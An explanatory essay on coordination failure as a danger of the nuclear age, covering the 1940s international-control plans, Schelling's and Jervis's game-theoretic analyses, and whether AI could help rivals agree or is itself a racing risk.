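# Coordination failure as the central danger of the nuclear age, and whether AI can help solve it

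## The claim and the concepts needed to judge it

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for every party than one they could have reached by acting together. The standard example is an arms race that leaves two rivals poorer and less safe than mutual restraint would have. Since 1944, some scientists, strategists and philosophers have argued that such failures are the main danger of the nuclear age, greater than any particular weapon. The physicists Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein made the argument early about the atomic bomb, and the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom later extended it to technology in general. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates the argument because AI might help rivals reach and keep agreements, but might also be the next thing they fail to agree about.

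The historian Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, gives a recent version. Bess puts nuclear weapons beside fossil fuels, synthetic biology and AI, and blames the weak control of all four mainly on the same habit: every nation fends for itself, and so builds whatever it fears that others will build first. Put that broadly, the claim is hard to test. It becomes easier once it is in pieces:

- Destructive knowledge accumulates and is hard to unlearn.
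- The means of agreeing on its control grow more slowly.
- Most of the remaining danger comes from that gap.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, and different evidence would count against each.

### What would count against the claim

A weapon that people once knew how to make, but no longer can, would count against the idea that destructive knowledge is hard to unlearn. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the bomb could become such a case. Much of the skill of designing one is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and which no document fully records. If the designers retire without training successors, a later state has to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

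Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, relies on the Soviet case. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviets still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. They spent part of that time producing plutonium in a country wrecked by the war, so lack of skill explains only part of the delay. Four years is also not very long, and Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

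But a bomb requires more than knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists, money and institutions able to run a large construction project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, proposes making disarmament hard to reverse by unmaking that whole system, including the skills. So the premise holds only in a weaker form. The physics will remain known, but the capacity to build a bomb decays if states let it. The premise is probably stronger for newer technologies. Bess expects synthetic biology and advanced AI to be much easier to make and hide than nuclear weapons.

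The premise that agreement grows more slowly than knowledge is harder to test, because the two have no common unit. Bess shares the worry but also supplies some of the best evidence against it. Over about 120 years, states created the League of Nations, the United Nations, the International Criminal Court and the European Union. Western Europe went from the ruins of a world war to a partial union in which war among the members is barely thinkable. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, credits direct contact between leaders and the openness that came from arms control talks with preventing a nuclear exchange during the Cold War. That inference is shaky, since luck could also explain the outcome. The number of institutions doesn't settle much either. A series of agreements that covered new weapons about as fast as states built them, and that held when relations turned bad, would seriously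 weaken the premise.

The boldest premise is that most of the remaining danger comes from the gap. It fails if the danger comes mostly from other sources, such as technical accidents that no feasible agreement would have prevented, or leaders who prefer a chance of domination to any deal on offer. Some sceptics doubt that the better joint outcome exists at all. The foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, treats mutually beneficial agreements that both sides keep as an American ideal that has put the United States at a disadvantage for a century. If that is right, many arms races are contests that one side can win, so they are not coordination failures by the definition above.

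A report by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research institute, gives the claim mixed support. It describes Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies as too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and the United States as feeling that it may need nuclear weapons to defend itself and its allies. According to the report, the leaders of these states feel that disarming unilaterally would destroy them politically. This mutual fear fits the claim well. But the report also describes adversaries, abroad and at home, who are reluctant to compromise, and better ways of reaching agreement do little for people who do not want to agree. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a paper on the history of the bomb, attributes the bomb's adoption and survival partly to disagreement over whether it threatened humanity's existence.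 Parties who do not think they share a danger will not work together to escape it, however good their institutions are.

### Two questions about AI

The AI systems that matter most here are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, advise, negotiate and act through software. They raise two questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is whether AI can narrow the gap, for instance by helping inspectors check a treaty or helping negotiators find terms. The forum post *LLMs as trusted mediators* considers two AI laboratories that would both like to slow down but dare not move first, and suggests language models as go-betweens that both could trust. The other question is whether AI is itself the larger threat, either because it makes nuclear war more likely or because the race to build it is dangerous in its own right. The answer to both could be yes,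 since AI could be excellent at counting missiles in satellite photographs and still be more dangerous than the missiles. Bess thinks that keeping AI in line with human interests will be close to impossible while the nations developing it compete as they do now. On that view, the danger from AI depends partly on whether anyone narrows the gap.

### Two kinds of coordination failure

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that both end in an arms race. Suppose two states each choose whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for one state, with higher being better, and the same table applies to its rival.

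In the prisoner's dilemma the points are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival shows restraint, arming brings 4 instead of 3. If the rival arms, arming brings 1 instead of 0. Arming is better either way, so both states arm and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by showing restraint. Trust does not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still arm to get 4, the highest payoff.

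In the assurance problem, also called the stag hunt, the points are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Now each state does best when both restrain. The name "stag hunt" comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to chase a smaller animal alone. What a state should do depends on the probability, *p*, that it thinks its rival will restrain. Restraint brings 4 if the rival also restrains and 0 if it arms, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Arming brings 3 if the rival restrains and 2 if it arms, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint will still arm if each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the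 other will restrain.

The two situations call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the incentives, such as penalties or the prospect of meeting again. Suppose the states play repeatedly, and each abandons restraint for good once the other has armed. A state that arms then gains 1 point in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Restraint can hold with these payoffs if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. In the assurance problem, the incentives are already good enough, but the states lack confidence in each other. A hotline, an inspection or a goodwill gesture that requires real sacrifice may be enough there, but would not solve a true prisoner's dilemma.

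In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) model two states that each prefer peace if the other does, but suspect the other of being a "bad" type that is aggressive no matter what. With the points above, their formula implies that both states arm once either thinks the other is more than one-third likely to be bad. For example, even if everybody knows that state A is not bad, A will arm if it thinks B is 40 per cent likely to be bad, and B, expecting this, will arm too. Staying under the one-third limit makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because two states that would prefer peace will still arm if each expects the other to.

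In laboratory experiments, people often cooperate less than the payoffs would allow. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had 70 students play sixteen such games at once for fifteen rounds, with a new partner every round. In the game whose threshold was exactly two-thirds, 44 per cent chose the cooperative option in the first round and only 10 per cent in the last. But the threshold alone did not determine how much people cooperated. In a slightly easier game, with a threshold of about 62 per cent, cooperation fell to 20 per cent when it was one of the sixteen, but rose to high levels among other students who played only that game. Cooperative habits also seem to transfer poorly between stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas. Duffy and Fehr (2014), in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, found that groups that had learned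 to cooperate in a repeated stag hunt did not carry this over to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These were students playing for a few dollars, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts of how governments will behave.

### Which situation are real rivals in?

Cold War researchers mostly modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. The psychologist Plous questioned this in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), using a survey of United States senators, answers from people standing in for the Soviet elite, and a review of both governments' declarations. Plous called the result a perceptual dilemma. As *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous 1993) explains, each side most prefers mutual reductions and most fears disarming while the other arms, but believes the other would most prefer to arm alone. Each side therefore has the preferences of an assurance problem but thinks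 its opponent has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Plous proposed a clear, time-limited series of disarmament steps to show the other side that it had misjudged. The evidence is suggestive at best, because politicians have every reason to describe their own wishes as peaceful and stand-ins are a poor guide to what Soviet leaders wanted.

The same disagreement has returned over AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that each cares more about its lead over the other than about absolute safety. Whoever pauses falls behind, so both cut safety to the minimum. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) counters this kind of argument by saying that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous for whoever runs it that each state should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. That would make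 the race an assurance problem. Which model fits depends on what governments believe winning would be worth, and evidence of that belief has to come from outside the payoff table.

Some situations fit neither table. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies brinkmanship as Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down and both do worst if neither does. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of conflict between states. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) concludes from survey experiments about a hypothetical war with Iran that people have no general approach to using nuclear weapons, and it warns against assuming that leaders will follow a single standard of rationality. The tables are still useful for asking whether a proposed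 remedy changes incentives or confidence, as long as the points aren't treated as measurements.

### Nuclear terms

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat depends on the victim's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. States usually get one by hiding missile submarines at sea. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A state that is good enough at counterforce can take away its opponent's second-strike capability.

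On the assurance problem, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) argues that states find it easier to trust if they can survive a surprise attack, because they can risk waiting to see what the other side does. If a secure second strike raises the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1 in the second table, the confidence a state needs that its rival will restrain falls from two-thirds to one-half. If the rival's counterforce weapons lower that value to −2 instead, the state needs to be at least 80 per cent sure. The security dilemma in the title is that steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Counterforce weapons are an acute case, because a state may buy them purely to limit the damage in a war, but its rival has to plan for their use in a first strike.

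Arms control means agreed limits between possible enemies on weapons, or on how states deploy and use them. It does not require friendship and need not aim at disarmament. Verification means gathering evidence on whether the parties keep an agreement and judging whether that evidence is sufficient. The payoffs in the first table illustrate its value. Suppose a lone violator of a treaty loses 2 points if inspectors catch it. Arming alone is then worth 4 minus twice the chance of detection, which is less than the value of mutual restraint only if that chance exceeds one-half. If detection is certain, arming alone is worth 2 points and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance problem, in which restraint is the better choice for each side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too.

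## 1944 to 1955: the first plans for international control, and why they failed

The sociologist William Ogburn gave the best-known account of how institutions lag behind technology in *Social Change* (1922), where he called the delay "cultural lag." He argued that inventions change material conditions first, and laws and customs catch up later. Factory machines, for example, were injuring workers long before most American states made employers pay compensation. In 1946 Ogburn applied the idea to the atomic bomb.

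The bomb only partly fits the pattern, because the first serious proposal for controlling it came a year before it existed. By the end of 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union had each put a plan before the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that no other weapon of the 1940s attracted proposals this radical. Both governments claimed to want control, and the puzzle is why they could not agree on it.

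### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the Anglo-American bomb project had got. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. The memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt stayed secret until he quoted it at length in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

Bohr argued that any lead in nuclear weapons would be temporary. The project had turned out smaller than expected, and each advance made the explosive materials easier to produce, so other countries would follow. Everyone would then live under a permanent threat, which could outweigh whatever the leading country had gained. To prevent a race prepared in secret, states would have to open their industry and even their military preparations to one another. Bohr thought they would agree to this only in return for a shared guarantee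 of security.

Bohr's more original idea was that the size of the concession could be an advantage, because governments could judge each other's sincerity only by discussing what each would give up. The need for control would therefore help create the trust that control required. This argument treats the race as an assurance problem. It also made timing important. A second memorandum, of March 1945, warned that an approach made after preparations were well advanced would look like coercion, which no great power would accept.

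Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing it had gone well, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, its main effect was to make the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. They also note that the 1944 proposal gave no details on stages, verification or what to do with existing weapons.

After the war, Bohr proposed openness as the first step. In 1948 he suggested to the American Secretary of State that the United States immediately offer full mutual access to information. He argued that even a refusal would help, because a government that refused would be admitting that its cause could not withstand scrutiny. He made the case for an "open world" in an open letter in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

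The argument's weakness is that openness is harder for some states than for others. Bohr conceded that it would demand more of countries where new social structures were "being built up in temporary seclusion", a euphemism for Stalin's Soviet Union. A police state has reasons to keep foreigners out even if it does not want an arms race, so its refusal to open up is weaker evidence of its plans for the bomb than Bohr supposed.

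### Einstein's appeal to the public

While Bohr tried to persuade statesmen, Albert Einstein appealed to the public. In 1946 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired, asked for $200,000 to teach people "a new type of thinking", as quoted on Time's *Science* page. By January 1947 its target was $1 million. In his fundraising letter, Einstein (1947) argued that there was no secret to protect and no defence against the bomb, so control could come only from the "aroused understanding and insistence" of the world's peoples.

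Einstein had already said that this thinking should lead to a world government. In the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found one with power over all military matters, and that the United States give it the secret of the bomb. He reasoned that as long as sovereign states keep their own armies, each has to prepare for war with the others. He admitted that he feared a world government could become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. It is harder to answer the practical objection that rivals would have to trust each other a great deal to create a common government, even though they would no longer need to trust each other's promises once it existed.

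The record also gives little support to the hope that an aroused public would demand international control. Zaidi and Dafoe report that news of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 caused one of the biggest drops in American support for it. Much of the public believed that a single "atomic secret" was the key to the bomb, and scientists had little success explaining that there wasn't one. People who believe in such a secret are likely to want it guarded.

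### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to the creation of a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a proposal to bring to it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of a federal power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supplied most of the scientific ideas. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which came out in March 1946 and which most people call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

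The consultants started out looking for a good inspection system, but they unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not work if states kept their own plants. Most of the steps toward building a bomb are the same as those toward building a power station, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended to do with its material. They cited an estimate that one gaseous diffusion plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Those inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, but few good engineers would want a career in policing. Each state would also have a motive to cheat first, because it would suspect the others of cheating.

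They proposed taking the dangerous work away from states. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, under licence, some power reactors. Several proposals since 2023 for controlling advanced AI borrow from this design.

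Ownership would have made cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the ore is for. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light". Large-scale inspection could then be limited mostly to raw materials. They suggested that the Authority might ask the International Court for something like a search warrant to inspect suspicious sites elsewhere.

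They also planned for the scheme's collapse. The Authority could never defend its plants against the country they stood in, so it would spread them around the world. A government that seized the plants on its territory would know that its rivals could do the same. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the government would still need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. Besides raising the chance of catching a violator, this arrangement would reduce what a state gained by breaking the agreement alone and improve the position of a state that kept its word. Each side would therefore need less trust in the other.

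The plan had technical faults. Its licensed power reactors depended on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be very hard to turn into bombs. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and Zaidi and Dafoe call relying on it a gamble on a speculative fix that history has not borne out. Controlling the uranium mines would also have become unworkable by the 1950s because prospectors had found so much ore, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an account from the Los Alamos laboratory.

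The larger gap was political. The report did not say when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to the bombs it already had. Barnard and colleagues argued that the timing of these steps would affect whether states accepted the plan, but not whether it would work once they had. That is true, but the report therefore left the hardest issue for negotiators to settle.

### What Baruch changed

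President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the report's proposed international authority and most of its powers, but added punishments for violations.

The earlier report omitted enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history. Baruch listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and demanded penalties as immediate and certain as possible. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that he wanted a simple majority to decide such cases.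 Baruch wanted speed because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Delegates warmly applauded the speech and then complained in private that the veto clause was "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, explained that it was also pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war, and no UN vote would stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. Baruch was therefore demanding a concession that would hurt Soviet pride and add almost nothing to American security, but he could hardly drop the clause after telling the American public it was vital.

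The order of steps mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system and the punishments were in operation. Zaidi and Dafoe see a "hidden U.S. veto" here, because the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and the United States could walk away after seeing the results. But Baruch inherited most of this from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which had already made raw materials the Authority's first task. Acheson had also stressed in his covering letter that the report's plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work.

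### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a plan that reversed the order. His three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have required states to promise never to use atomic weapons, stop producing them, and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each state would also have had to pass laws within six months to punish violations severely, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

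| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous plants** | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| **First step** | Survey and control of uranium | A working control system, starting with uranium | A ban on atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Given up at an unspecified later stage | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months |
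| **Punishment** | Left open | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National laws and the Security Council, with the veto |

The obvious American objection was that only the United States had any bombs to destroy, and it would be destroying them before anybody could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. At the end of July Gromyko told the commission's control committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but also that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he said only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had also doubted that inspection was enough, but it had proposed international ownership to make up for this, while Gromyko's draft offered no substitute.

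The Soviet position did shift slightly. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces the change through Stalin's papers. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal from his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for special inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would still have had its veto. At the end of December the UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still failed, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

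### Four explanations

One explanation is that each plan asked the other side to begin by giving up what it most wanted to keep. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking to learn about both before deciding whether to continue. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a state that had received its rival's half of the bargain would do better to stop there than to deliver its own. Neither side could credibly promise to finish, which later theorists of war would call a commitment problem.

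Taking smaller steps in turn might have reduced the stakes, but some concessions are hard to divide or take back. Once inspectors have located a country's atomic plants, its enemies know where to bomb. This was a reasonable worry for the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe name several American generals who favoured attacking it before it had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied Washington without looking to Moscow like a threat to its existence. The United States also had reason to hide how few bombs it had. In January 1946 it had about seven, while one group of its own war planners assumed an arsenal of 196.

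That mistake points to a second explanation, secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, controlled most of the information about it and usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had said in 1944 that it could take as little as four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Officials who expected a monopoly lasting decades had little reason to trade it away. Secrecy explains Washington's lack of urgency well but the Soviet refusal less well, because Stalin's spies had kept him informed. More accurate forecasts would not necessarily have produced a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe think better intelligence about the Soviet programme could have led to a preventive strike instead.

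Others blame Stalin for the failure. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes him as close to his own bomb and unwilling to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. "Close" reflects some hindsight, since in 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American weapons either. A ruler who wanted a deal but did not expect to get one would also have started a crash programme, so the programme alone does not show that Stalin would have refused any deal. His hostility to foreign inspectors is better evidence that he would have.

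The last explanation is that neither side was negotiating sincerely. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, along with any technical information it could pick up. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise, but they note that the historian Shane Maddock judges the Baruch Plan more harshly, as a propaganda ploy from the start. Oppenheimer called the plan a negotiating position and not a basis for agreement. The charge of insincerity does not apply to everyone, since the Acheson-Lilienthal Report seems to have been a sincere proposal. Insincerity may also have been as much a result of the deadlock as a cause of it, because governments that expect talks to fail prepare to blame each other.

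### Was there a deal to miss?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one of these causes would not have prevented it. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as less conflict over Europe and Asia, or a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power.

Summerscales puts more weight on Baruch, arguing that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on trust and cautiously interested the Soviets, whereas they rejected Baruch's version at once because of its sanctions, its attack on the veto and its lack of security assurances. This probably overstates the contrast. The Soviets could be cautiously interested without being willing to let an international agency own their mines, and the order of steps that *Pravda* attacked was already largely in the earlier report. Baruch made a bad offer worse, but it is hard to identify a time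 when Stalin would have accepted the earlier report's terms.

Given what both governments believed in 1946, there was also probably no deal on comprehensive control that both would have preferred to no deal. Giving up national atomic weapons would have left the United States facing the larger Soviet army in Europe without its best weapon. The Soviet Union would have had to hand its mines and plants to an agency that Skobeltsyn expected to be American in practice.

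American leaders expected a long monopoly on the bomb, but it lasted only four years. The number of atomic and hydrogen bombs passed 100 in 1949 and had passed 10,000 by 1959. Had they foreseen this, American leaders might have valued an agreement much more highly. It is less clear that Stalin would have, since the race brought him equality with the United States. The early arms race was therefore a coordination failure only if both countries would have been better off under a control scheme they could actually have reached, and the case for that is stronger for the United States.

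If there was a missed chance, it was probably Bohr's proposal to tell Stalin about the bomb in 1944 or early 1945. Telling him then would have revealed little that his spies had not already reported, and it would have come before the Soviet crash programme. It might well have achieved nothing, but it risked so little that even a small chance of success made it worth trying, which was not true of every step in the plans of 1946.

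### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. That July the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before dying in April. Nine other scientists from both sides of the Cold War also signed it. Russell's position had changed since the late 1940s, when, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount, he wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace.

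The manifesto is best known for asking humanity to renounce war, but it also argued that a ban on hydrogen bombs would not be enough. Promises made in peacetime would not survive the outbreak of a war, and both sides would start making the bombs again, since a side that did so alone would win. The signatories still wanted a ban, as part of a general reduction in arms. They argued that any agreement between East and West would lower tension, and that if each side believed the other had really given up its bombs, both would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. Unlike Baruch and Gromyko, they saw value in an agreement that fell well short of solving the problem.

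## 1950s to 1990s: how rivals who both want to avoid war can still fight

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto treated the fear of surprise attack as a danger separate from any quarrel between East and West. Three years later, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether that fear could drive two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) illustrated the problem with a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

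### How much fear it takes

Schelling's first model did not support the intuition that such fears feed on each other until a small chance of attack becomes a large one. Suppose that peace is worth 1 point to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a war that both start at once 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking through error or madness after deciding not to. If that chance is 20 per cent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50 per cent, and below that, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the danger. If even one side's chance is above 50 per cent, war is certain, because the other will attack in self-defence.

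In the assurance problem, too, a slight loss of confidence can change what a state does. Restraint is the better choice only if the state is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will also show restraint. At 70 per cent, it gets 2.8 points on average by restraining and 2.7 by arming. At 65 per cent, it gets 2.6 by restraining and 2.65 by arming, so it arms. A rival that foresees this arms too, and each ends up with 2 points instead of 4.

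A gradual spiral did appear when Schelling gave each side an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that becomes more afraid will react to weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to react to weaker evidence too. The spiral may not level off, and even if it does, both sides face more danger than if they had agreed to require stronger evidence before attacking. Such an agreement is hard to police because it concerns how long a commander will wait to be sure.

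Schelling concluded that how well weapons could survive an attack could matter more than their number. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each missile fired at its arsenal has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker needs about 200 missiles to overcome an arsenal of 200, but 800 to overcome 400 and 2,400 to overcome 800. Larger arsenals on both sides would therefore make a first strike harder. He admitted that this calculation was greatly simplified, and it depends on each missile carrying one warhead. If each missile carries ten separately aimed warheads, 240 missiles are enough to overcome 800. A limit on numbers can therefore make a first strike more or less tempting, depending on what the remaining weapons can do.

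### Agreeing without talking

Enemies may be unable to negotiate, or may fear that offering to talk will make them look weak. Schelling thought they could still settle on limits through tacit bargaining, in which each acts on what it expects the other to expect. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a plan and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called an answer that stands out to everyone a focal point.

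Focal points also work when interests conflict. In another puzzle, two commanders each had to choose a line for their troops to occupy, and they would fight if the lines overlapped or left a gap. More than 60 per cent of the players on each side chose the river. The 15 who did not choose it drew 14 different lines. The river might give one side worse land, but that side could not expect the other to choose any other line. "No nuclear weapons" is a similarly clear limit in a war, while "only small nuclear weapons" is not, because no particular size is the obvious place to stop.

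A mediator can create a focal point just by making a suggestion. In one of the puzzles, a man has lost $16 and offers the finder $2, but the finder wants half. Each must write down a claim, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than $16. A respected mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, then leaves without hearing a reply. All 15 players claimed the amounts the mediator suggested.

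Schelling called his samples unscientific. His players also had a strong reason to agree because they got nothing if they didn't, whereas governments usually still have something without a deal. A focal point helps governments choose among deals that both sides already prefer to continued fighting, but it cannot create such a deal.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. Jervis illustrates it with the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could protect its shipping, but that fleet could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. A German fleet strong enough to prevent this could have exposed Britain to invasion. Habits of thought made such problems worse. A 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or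 if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a state can defend itself with weapons that are visibly different from those it would need to attack.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Each state's search for safety threatens the others, and waiting is risky | States still alarm each other, but modest forces can keep all of them safe |
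| **Weapons differ** | Peaceful states can show what they are, but may find defence too expensive | Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

What leaders believe about these conditions matters as much as the facts. In 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that would favour the attacker, so they wanted to move first. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. In the 1930s Britain and France believed that defence had the advantage, which made them slower to arm against a Germany that intended to attack. A state that understands the security dilemma must still work out whether its rival is aggressive or frightened, and mistaking an aggressor for a frightened neighbour can be disastrous.

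Defensive weapons are also often hard to tell from offensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said the difference depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. The British Foreign Secretary John Simon answered this kind of objection in the 1930s by pointing out that some cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred. Fixed fortifications, for example, cannot be used to invade anyone. The naval agreements of the 1920s applied the same distinction to whole fleets. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which would have made it hard for either to attack the other's home waters.

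Nuclear weapons reverse the usual roles of offensive and defensive weapons. No state can defend its cities against a large nuclear attack, but both sides can have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. Jervis argues that this is as good as an advantage for defence. A system that protected one side's cities would be threatening, because that side could then attack without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines are more reassuring than missiles on land, since they are poor weapons for destroying the other side's submarines. A state could therefore show that it did not plan a first strike by giving up its means of hunting those submarines. However, navies also want those means for protecting merchant ships, so a state that kept them would not necessarily be planning a first strike.

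### The bargaining range

The security dilemma explains why peaceful states arm and become suspicious, but they could still negotiate instead of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made why they sometimes fail to do so the central puzzle. Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so two rational states should prefer to agree in advance on roughly what they expect a war to bring them.

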